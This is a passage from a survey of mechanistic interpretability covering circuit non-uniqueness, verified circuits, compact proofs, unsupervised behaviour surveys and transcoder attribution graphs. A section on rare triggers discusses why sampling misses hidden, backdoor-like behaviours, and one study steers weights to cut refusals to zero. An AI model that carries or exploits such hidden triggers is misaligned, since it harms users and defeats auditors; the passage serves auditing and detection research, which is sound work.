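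These counts overstate the number of rival mechanisms. A working circuit usually still works when a harmless neuron is added, so many of the 85 circuits may be larger versions of others. The OR and AND readings in the example above would also merge into one if the neuron could be described as adding its inputs. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler explanations still left more than one. How many explanations to expect in a large model is also unclear. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, but a language model learns far more tasks.

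In reply to their own result, Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. By this standard, a researcher needs to choose between two explanations only if they differ on something she might observe or do.

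The reply is reasonable, but it requires more than the usual tests. Two circuits that each compute XOR in isolation may lead to different predictions about what happens when a researcher removes one of them from the full network. An auditor who wants to disable a harmful behaviour needs an explanation that predicts this correctly. If all the remaining explanations led to the same predictions for every such intervention, she could use any of them. Researchers therefore have to decide when two circuits count as the same before a complete list of circuits is a well-defined goal. The exhaustive searches show that the usual criteria don't determine this, even in a network with six hidden neurons.

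### Certified circuits

An ordinary faithfulness test covers only the inputs the researcher tries. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verification to search for circuits. Verification can prove that a network meets a condition for every input in a continuous region. A verifier works with ranges instead of single values. If one value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.2, their difference lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The verifier carries these ranges through to the output. If the final range is too wide to show whether the condition holds, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time.

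Hadad and colleagues try to certify that a circuit agrees with the full model over an input region, defined as all images within a small distance of a few sample images. They join the full model and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

One way to certify that a circuit is robust to a range of patches is to fix its input at a sample image while the full model's input varies over a region. Components outside the circuit are patched with their values from the full model. A proof then shows that the circuit gives nearly the right output for every patch the region can produce, not just for zeros, averages or a few sampled values.

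Their final guarantee is minimality, which comes in four strengths. They illustrate these with a network that combines six components by XOR. Component 1 carries the input *x*₂, components 2 and 3 both carry *x*₁, components 4 and 5 both carry *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and component 6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs *x*₂. For each strength, the table gives a circuit that meets it but not the next.

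| Strength | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable to the circuit | 1 and 6 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | 1 |

The last two circuits share no components, yet both give the right output for every input. Certifying that a circuit is subset-minimal therefore doesn't show that it is the only such circuit.

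The basic search tries removing components one at a time, much as ACDC does with edges, but keeps a removal only if the verifier can prove that the circuit still meets the conditions. The resulting circuit is subset-minimal if adding components never breaks a working circuit. Ordinary faithfulness tests don't guarantee this, because a circuit can fail when it gains a component that pushes the output away from the right answer. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both agreement over a region and robustness to patches does guarantee it, if the range of patches is broad enough.

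The search for the smallest circuit uses blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components without which no circuit works, so every working circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set. The size of the smallest selection that does so is a lower bound on the size of any working circuit, and if the selection itself works, it is the smallest circuit. Finding this selection is also NP-hard, so it can be slow in the worst case, but existing solvers often do it quickly in practice. Blocking sets can also reveal backups, because two components that can stand in for each other form a blocking set together but not individually.

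The experiments used four small image networks. The table shows the results for agreement over an input region, where each circuit had to cover three sample images and their surroundings. The ordinary search checked only the sample images and took less than a second.

| Task | Components in the network | Average size, ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that held over the region | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
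|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Objects and animals | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most of the ordinary circuits failed on some input very close to the images used to find them. The certified circuits held for every input in the region and were only slightly larger. But stronger guarantees can require circuits that include nearly the whole network and so explain very little about it. When the researchers allowed each pixel of a digit to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average certified circuit grew to 29 of the 31 neurons. In the object network, circuits certified against a range of patches kept about 66 of the 72 filters.

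The method is far from working on language models. Certifying a circuit in the object network took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, testing each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small once would take about 15 days, and each proof would be much harder because the network is much larger. Even on the small networks in the main experiments, between 1% and 5% of the robustness checks timed out.

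Other researchers have obtained guarantees for larger models by proving something narrower. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a circuit won't change if someone edits a few of the examples used to find it. They run an existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that the search selects consistently. A formula then converts the consistency threshold τ and the probability *p* of deleting each example into the number of edits the circuit can withstand:

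$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.6, the guarantee covers a single edit. With larger sets of examples it covers more, up to 59 in the reported tests.

On GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for the indirect object task was as accurate as the one from EAP-IG and had 58% fewer edges, though it still contained 13% of the model's edges. The guarantee addresses the instability of the search but doesn't show that the model relies on the circuit. Certification also tends to discard backup edges, as does the majority rule for repeated searches.

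Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved several properties of a three-edge circuit that selects a single or double closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2 small. On all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, the circuit produces the correct mark, and small changes to the final internal state do not alter its output. Each edge is also necessary on at least some of the prompts. However, Somani had to rebuild the model first. He replaced its attention and activation functions with ones that are easier to verify, removed its normalization layers, substituted short programs for the attention heads in the circuit, and adjusted the programs' outputs. For the similar task of selecting a closing bracket, he found an exact circuit only by keeping all 144 attention heads. The proofs apply to the rebuilt model, so they provide little evidence about how an ordinary model handles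 quotation marks.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified how closely sparse dictionaries and transcoders (sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer) match the parts of a language model they are meant to describe. They worked on one layer at a time because current verifiers can't handle a full language model. Their checks covered the region around the internal states produced by replacing words with synonyms. In GPT-2, the match was worse in later layers. Further training designed for verification reduced the largest possible error of one dictionary by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. The model itself may be part of the reason, since its next-token prediction changed for 21% of single-word substitutions.

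These guarantees make a claim about one circuit or one layer much more secure, but they don't bring researchers closer to a list of all circuits. A person still has to choose the images, prompts or examples that each guarantee covers.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to measure how well researchers understand a whole model. Running a model on every possible input proves how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works, but the proof is extremely long. Someone who knows how the model works can skip most of the cases, so a better explanation should lead to a shorter proof of the same guarantee.

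"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

There are about 16.8 million possible sequences. One way to shorten the proof is to use the weighted average that attention takes. Suppose the largest and last numbers are fixed. If the model is right whenever the remaining places contain only copies of those two numbers and one other number, it is also right for any mixture. The proof then has to cover combinations of three numbers instead of four. Shorter proofs also use the explanation of how attention depends on a number's size.

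To keep a proof valid, the researchers assume that whatever they haven't explained does as much damage as possible. This is a much harsher test than ordinary ablation. The table shows some results, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the paths through the model separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
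| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of how errors add up | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the direct path from input to output, with a crude error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. For even shorter proofs, the guaranteed accuracy drops quickly, although the models are almost always right. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely, which supports using these proofs to grade explanations.

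*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the idea to competing explanations of small networks that learn operations from group theory, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. Its new explanation gave stronger guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier ones, which is evidence that the earlier explanations left out part of the mechanism. Yip and colleagues' bound for modular addition belongs to the same line of work.

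The main obstacle to larger models is that small unexplained errors build up. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how this happens with a bound on the error after layer *l*:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

Here *K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an error it receives, and *t* is the new error it adds. Suppose every layer adds an error of 0.01 and can at most double the error it receives. After 12 layers, the bound is about 41, more than 4,000 times the error each layer adds. The real errors may mostly cancel out, but a proof that relies on this must include an explanation of why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

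The same 2026 paper also removes the need to write a new proof by hand for every model. It gives a general recipe for building a proof from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that describes many layers with one shared set of features. In tests on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the recipe gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the full model. Much of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron at once. Penalizing this overlap during training helped. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, the penalized crosscoder retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one.

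*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that certified circuits and compact proofs both remain limited to small models, and that neither identifies a uniquely correct circuit. Compact proofs still come closer than certified circuits to testing whether an explanation covers a whole model. Any unexplained part of the model weakens a compact proof's guarantee, because the proof has to allow for the worst that part could do, whereas a harmful mechanism that stays inactive throughout an ordinary ablation test has no effect on the score. The proof also covers performance on every input in the chosen distribution, so nobody would have to list the model's behaviours first.

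A guarantee about average performance may not rule out rare harmful behaviour. A proof could target such behaviour directly, but someone would first have to think of it and define it precisely enough for a computer to recognize.

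## Surveys of behaviours that nobody chose in advance

Almost every method so far starts with a behaviour that a person has named. Some researchers instead run a model on a large body of text, group the predictions it seems to make in similar ways, and then look for what each group has in common.

### Clustering predictions by their gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's abilities consist of separate skills, which they call quanta, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. If they are right, understanding a network comes down to listing its quanta. Their method for finding them has four steps:

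1. Run the model on many tokens of ordinary text and record its error in predicting each one.
2. For each token, compute the gradient of the error with respect to the model's weights. This shows how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients, and score their similarity as 1 minus the angle divided by 180°.
4. Treat the similarities as the strengths of links in a network, and split the network where the links are weak. The researcher sets the number of clusters.

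Two predictions that rely on the same part of the model should be sensitive to the same weights. Suppose a model had only three weights, and three predictions had the gradients (3, 4, 0), (4, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 5). The first two are about 16° apart, so their angular similarity is 0.91. Each is at right angles to the third, so its similarity to the third is 0.5.

Michaud and colleagues applied this method to 10,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, using Pythia-70M. They kept only tokens that the model predicted with a probability above 90%. They also left out many tokens that continued repeated text, because these are common and the method grouped them badly. They chose to use 400 clusters for the examples they inspected, so that number is not a finding about the model.

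The researchers checked quality mainly by reading the clusters, and found many but not all of them coherent. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason, but one contained various numbers that each continued a sequence. The researchers also tested the method on a small network trained on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies they had set. Gradients were more similar on average for predictions from the same subtask than for predictions from different ones, but cluster sizes did not match the known frequencies. The method can therefore suggest skills to study, but it is a poor guide to how often a model uses them.

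The theory also suggests how long a full list might be. It holds that the *k*-th most common skill has a frequency of

$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

and the rate at which larger Pythia models improve implies that α is about 0.083. If every prediction used exactly one skill, the 400 most common skills would then account for about 42% of predictions, and the most common million for about 70%. These percentages are only illustrative. Michaud and colleagues found that most predictions improve gradually as models grow, which suggests that they draw on several skills. But if the frequencies are anything like this, a survey would reach the common behaviours quickly and then need an enormous number of further clusters to cover the rest.

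### A circuit for every cluster

A cluster contains examples of a skill but doesn't show how the model performs it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) added a search for the mechanism. They trained sparse dictionaries on the attention layers, MLP layers and residual stream of Pythia-70M and used the learned features as the nodes of their circuits. They also included nodes for each dictionary's error, which was 1% to 15% of the variation in activity.

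Their pipeline selects the model's confident, correct predictions on text from the Pile, again leaving out repeated text, and describes each prediction with a list of numbers. They tried five kinds of description: the model's raw activity, the activity of the learned features, the estimated effect of each of these two on the prediction, and the gradients that Michaud and colleagues had used. They clustered 8,192 predictions at a time, or 100,000 when they used a faster algorithm on the gradients.

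For each cluster, the pipeline then estimates how much the model's error would change if each feature were set to zero. Like EAP-IG, it uses averaged gradients to estimate these effects. It sums the effects across token positions and averages them over the examples in the cluster. Features with large effects become nodes, and a similar estimate selects the edges. Because the replacement value is zero, nobody has to write contrasting prompts.

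The result was thousands of clusters, each with its own circuit, for behaviours that nobody had chosen. But Marks and colleagues say that how to evaluate these clusters and circuits is an open problem, and they relied mostly on examples. They measured faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, a task they picked themselves. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on that task, though the test left the earliest layers intact. The circuit they explained in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

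Two annotated examples show why the second stage is useful. In one cluster, the model predicted "to" before a verb, and the circuit had two routes, one for phrases such as "They were excited to" and another for phrases such as "They asked us to". A cluster of numbered sequences also combined two mechanisms. Some features helped predict the next item in any sequence, while others detected a particular number in a repeated pattern.

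### Newer ways to group behaviour

Clustering puts each prediction in one group, even if the model used several skills to make it. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) avoids this by describing each training document's gradient as a combination of a few components from a learned set of 500. The most coherent components corresponded to tasks such as refusing requests, doing arithmetic and answering trivia questions, although the method had no labels for these tasks. Rosser also tested components by shifting the model's weights along them. One shift raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and another cut systematic refusals from 50% to zero. These tests are better evidence than reading examples because they show that a component can control the behaviour. However, a direction in weight space is not yet a circuit, and the named tasks come from the most coherent of the 500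 components.

The older surveys also study how a model predicts text that other people wrote, whereas an auditor usually cares about what the model itself writes. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sample many continuations of a prompt and group them by meaning and by a measure of how the prompt influenced them inside the model. They found groups this way that they missed when they used only one of the two. The method still requires someone to supply the prompt, though not to specify the output in advance.

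*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups examples directly by their circuits. It scores every edge for each example, keeps the strongest edges, and groups examples with similar sets of edges, using a statistical rule to choose the number of groups. The paper tests this method on mixtures of about 1,000 examples from familiar tasks, such as arithmetic and identifying the indirect object. Such mixtures make the groups easier to check, but they don't show what the method would find in unsorted text.

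### Modules shared between tasks

A survey could list reusable parts instead of behaviours. Merullo and colleagues found shared heads by comparing two circuits by hand. *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) automates the comparison with a method called ModCirc. ModCirc finds a circuit for each of several tasks, takes the parts that at least two circuits share, and trains a second network to divide these parts into modules. GPT-4 or a similar model then describes each module from the words that activate it most.

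The main experiment used Med-LLaMA, a medical language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers extracted modules from four medical tasks and tested them on four others. They defined reusability as the share of tasks whose circuits contain a given module. ModCirc scored 0.32 to 0.37, while simpler methods scored at most 0.21. They defined consistency as the largest share of tasks on which a module's descriptions agree. ModCirc scored 0.26 to 0.40, no better overall than the simpler methods. The same modules therefore appeared in different circuits, but there was little evidence that they had the same function in each.

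In GPT-2 small, modules from four other language tasks included 23 of the 25 components that He and colleagues counted in the hand-traced indirect object circuit. This figure doesn't penalize a method for including unrelated components. Some module descriptions are also vague. One module contains two name movers and an S-inhibition head, but its description, "extracting and assessing contextual relevance", could apply to much of a language model.

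Overlap between circuits can also result from the choice of units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for 1,000 examples across six tasks. Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers overlapped heavily, mostly because they contained the same MLP layers, so they revealed little about any particular task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their tasks but varied from one example to the next. Before treating a shared part as a reusable module, researchers would need to show that it does the same thing in each task.

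*Circuit Compositions* (2024) tested reuse more directly in a model that edits strings of symbols. Circuits for similar operations overlapped and partly worked on each other's tasks, and combining circuits reproduced more complex operations. But the ten operations came from an artificial grammar designed to be modular, so ordinary language may not divide as neatly. In *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a hierarchy of functions among the modules their own algorithm finds.

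All the tasks in ModCirc came from researchers, so the method automates the search for shared parts without surveying what the model can do.

### Grouping by susceptibility

A susceptibility measures how a component would respond to a small shift in the data distribution, such as one that makes a particular token slightly more common after a particular text. Researchers estimate it without retraining the model on new data. They sample many slightly altered versions of the model's weights, favouring those that still predict well, and calculate

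$$\chi = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\right]$$

Here *L* is the average prediction error, ℓ is the error on token *y* after text *x*, and φ is the rise in average error when only component *C* changes. The susceptibility is negative if changes to *C* that harm predictions in general harm the prediction of *y* even more, and positive if they harm it less.

The results form a table with a row for each token and a column for each component. *Structural Inference* (2025) looked for columns that vary together in a model with 3 million parameters and no MLP layers. One of the main patterns linked repeated text to the attention heads that earlier work had identified as the induction circuit. The search therefore grouped components without starting from a chosen behaviour, but the circuit was already known and the model was tiny.

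In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped the rows instead. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, linked each token to its nearest neighbours, and searched for groups with many internal links and few external ones. They found 510 clusters. The method put asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for formatting in separate clusters, and it grouped different tokens that had the same function, such as "will", "must" and "should".

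The researchers used a language model to label the clusters and then reviewed the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 50.8% also matched a feature in a sparse dictionary trained on Pythia-70M, meaning that the feature was unusually active on the relevant token in at least 80% of the sampled examples. Most of the matched features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters. These checks show that the patterns are real, but they don't identify the circuit behind each one.

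The clusters averaged 976 tokens and together contained about 498,000, or 64% of the sample. The other 36% belonged to no cluster, and most of them were in a dense central mass that the algorithm could not divide.

The same procedure found only 241 to 358 clusters in five larger Pythia models, with 249 in the largest, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The larger models presumably don't have fewer behaviours. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as models grow. If so, the number of clusters depends on the method as much as on the model. Running the procedure on models of this size also takes up to five days on as many as 40 GPUs. Later in 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* addressed the underlying theory for larger models.

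### What a survey leaves out

None of these surveys shows that it has covered all of a model's behaviours, because the results depend on what the researchers put in, especially the text. Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, one of which consists of automatically generated mathematics problems. They found clusters for the opening words of such problems and for the brackets in multiple-choice answers. When Michaud and colleagues used children's stories instead, one cluster consisted of "time" after "Once upon a".

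In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous author testingthewaters argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing explanations on gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and prompts designed to get around safety training, all of which are uncommon in a sample of ordinary text.

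Some surveys narrow the sample further by keeping only confident, correct predictions. This excludes the tokens that contribute most to the model's average error. It also excludes cases in which the model would write something that is not in the original text, where an auditor would expect to find many harmful behaviours.

The measure of similarity changes the clusters too. When Gordon and colleagues replaced their sampling of good weights with simple random noise, they found 288 clusters instead of 510, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) grouped prompts for the indirect object task by their circuits and found several families instead of one universal circuit. Describing the circuits by edges instead of components tended to separate the sentence templates better, and the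 groupings differed between models. Researchers who choose different units could count different numbers of mechanisms in the same data.

### Behaviours too rare to sample

A larger sample would catch more behaviours, but a critical one can be too rare for any practical sample. Suppose a trigger occurs independently on one token in a billion. The chance that it never appears in a sample of 100 million tokens is

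$$(1-10^{-9})^{10^8} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$$

or about 90%. The table gives the chance of missing a behaviour entirely for other frequencies and sample sizes. The two smaller samples match the largest ones that Marks and colleagues and Gordon and colleagues used.

| Frequency of the trigger | 100,000 tokens | 780,000 tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 0.04% | Almost zero |
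| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 92% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.99% | 99.92% | 90% |

A sample would need about 3 billion tokens to have a 95% chance of including the one-in-a-billion trigger at least once. A single example would still not form a cluster, because Gordon and colleagues discard groups of fewer than 20 tokens. In their sample, a behaviour would have to occur about once in 39,000 tokens for its expected count to reach 20. Real triggers may also come in bursts, with many in one document and none in thousands of others, which makes a sample more likely to miss them all at the same average frequency. If the trigger never occurs in the kind of text being sampled, no sample size is enough.

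Such a behaviour can still matter. A trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about a thousand times a day in a service that processed a trillion tokens a day. A single occurrence could do serious harm if the model had access to important computer systems. Someone who knew the trigger could also use it deliberately, however rare it was in ordinary text.

Inspecting the weights could help because they contain a mechanism even when no input activates it. For example, Wang and colleagues tested name copying using the heads' weights, without running the model on whole sentences. A similar check might show what an unused component would do if activated. It would not necessarily show which inputs activate it, and it would still require units that people can interpret.

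Researchers could also generate unusual inputs instead of waiting for them. If a generator made the one-in-a-billion trigger 10,000 times as common, 100 million tokens would contain about a thousand examples. Generating text at random would rarely achieve this. For example, a trigger made of four particular tokens in order would be one of more than 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences from Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000. A more promising approach might be to look in the weights for features that stay inactive throughout the sample, then search for inputs that activate them. Such inputs could still exist if the search found nothing, but researchers can estimate how often a search succeeds by testing it on models with planted behaviours.

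## Replacement models and attribution graphs

Since 2024, researchers have trained substitutes for a model's MLP layers and traced circuits through them. The substitutes' units are easier to interpret than neurons. A researcher supplies one prompt and gets a graph of the steps that led to the next token, without having to supply a behaviour, paired prompts or a metric.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a network trained to imitate one MLP layer. It receives the layer's input and predicts the layer's output, using many more units than the layer has. These units are called features, and only a few are active at once. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and stays at zero unless the sum passes a threshold. An active feature multiplies its own fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the transcoder's output. Training minimizes the squared difference between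 the predicted and real outputs, plus a penalty on active features.

Sparse dictionaries re-express a layer's activity but do not change its computation. An effect of one dictionary feature on another must still be traced through the MLP layers between them, where each feature's effect depends on all the others. A transcoder removes this obstacle by replacing the MLP layer.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer but helps to predict the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

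$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

where *a*ᵏ holds the activations of the features that read at layer *k*, and *W* holds the vectors that those features write to layer ℓ.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs because models often amplify the same information in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph hides. If the original model also works this way, the shorter graph misdescribes it.

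Researchers at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. When they replaced every MLP layer in the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They excluded predictions that the original model got wrong or made with more than 80% confidence, and the confident ones are probably the easiest to match.

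### A graph for one prompt

A model that changes half of its answers is a poor guide to the original, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt:

1. Run the original model. Record where each attention head attends and how much each normalization step rescales the residual stream.
2. Hold these values fixed and replace the MLP layers with the transcoder.
3. At every layer and token, add an error node that supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one.
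4. Compute the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error node on each later feature and on the logits.
5. Prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
6. Change some features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The error nodes make the replacement model's output on this prompt identical to the original model's, but they have no inputs, so a researcher cannot trace a path back past an error node.

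With attention and normalization fixed, the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here *a* is the source's activation, and the weight *w* is the dot product of the vector the source writes and the vector the target reads. If the source writes (1, 0, 2) and the target reads with (0.5, 1, 0), the weight is 0.5. For features at different tokens, the weight also includes the copying matrices of the attention heads between them and the recorded amounts of attention. The invented numbers below show the inputs to a feature that promotes the answer "Austin".

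| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| "Capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| "Houston" feature | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 12.5% |
| Error node | – | – | 0.3 | 7.5% |

The edges add up to 3.0, which is the target's activation if it exceeds the threshold. Pruning uses the last column, which ignores signs. If the "Austin" feature in turn supplies 40% of the input to the final logit, the "Texas" feature's influence along this path is 50% of 40%, or 20%. The algorithm adds up these products over all paths and keeps the most influential nodes.

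Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. It doesn't measure whether the graph includes backup parts. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without involving an error node, so it penalizes long paths more. If error nodes supply a fifth of the input at each step, a two-step path keeps 64% of its influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. On one representative prompt, the cross-layer transcoder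 and ordinary transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorized this answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

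The graph contained a shortcut and a two-step route. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the original model made it name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not produce "Sacramento".

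Other parts of the testing provide weaker evidence than they seem to. The researchers keep attention fixed when they change a feature, so the way they built the graph almost guarantees a direct effect on the next feature. Only later effects, especially on the model's answer, can really show that the graph is wrong. The researchers also often had to push features to negative values to change an answer, when setting them to zero should have been enough. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

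The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is rough and depends on which prompts they tried and what they counted as satisfying, but it includes failures, which the hand-traced studies did not count.

### A test on a known mechanism

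In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire check the method against the circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 small, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced by hand. The Goodfire team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features. The replacement model predicted the same token as the original 59% of the time. The team then built an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and examined the most influential features across about 100 start years.

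Many of the features were relevant. Several promoted larger numbers and, in ordinary text, were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. The researchers found these features without the elaborate patching experiments of the original study.

But the features were less tidy than the neurons in the hand-traced circuit. The most influential feature for one answer promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. One feature responded only to start years from 6 to 14, and another only to 11. Another promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Yet another promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

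Some of this untidiness may come from examining features one at a time, since the neurons in the original circuit could compare years only in combination. Goodfire also selected the features with a single prompt, which favours those specific to 1711. The replication therefore supports the method as a quick way to find relevant parts, but it doesn't show that those parts together form the known mechanism.

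### Weights that hold for every input

Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", because each graph covers the model's computation on a single input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To list a model's circuits, researchers would want connections that hold for every input.

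In a replacement model built from transcoders, part of each edge's weight comes from the direct path through the residual stream and depends only on the vector that one feature writes and the vector that the other reads. This part, called the virtual weight, is the same for every prompt, so it seems that a researcher could in principle use the virtual weights to draw a wiring diagram of the whole replacement model.

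The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap by accident. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, so if the accidental overlap were large for just one pair in a million, there would be 50 million strong but meaningless connections. Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights of 1,000 features in the research model on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, many were between features that were never active together.

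They tried two remedies. One was to consider only features that were active on a narrow task. On two-digit addition, most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for final digits of 6 and 9 fed features for a sum ending in 5. The single-prompt graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku had a similar structure, with separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, though the same logic predicts 92. This remedy also requires someone to choose the task.

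The other remedy weights each connection by how often the two features are active together:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]} \, V_{st}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted toward moments when the target is strongly active. The next table applies the formula to three invented connections.

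| Connection | Virtual weight | Source's average activation when the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental, features never active together | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Real, source excites target | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Real, source always switches target off | −5 | 0 | 0 |

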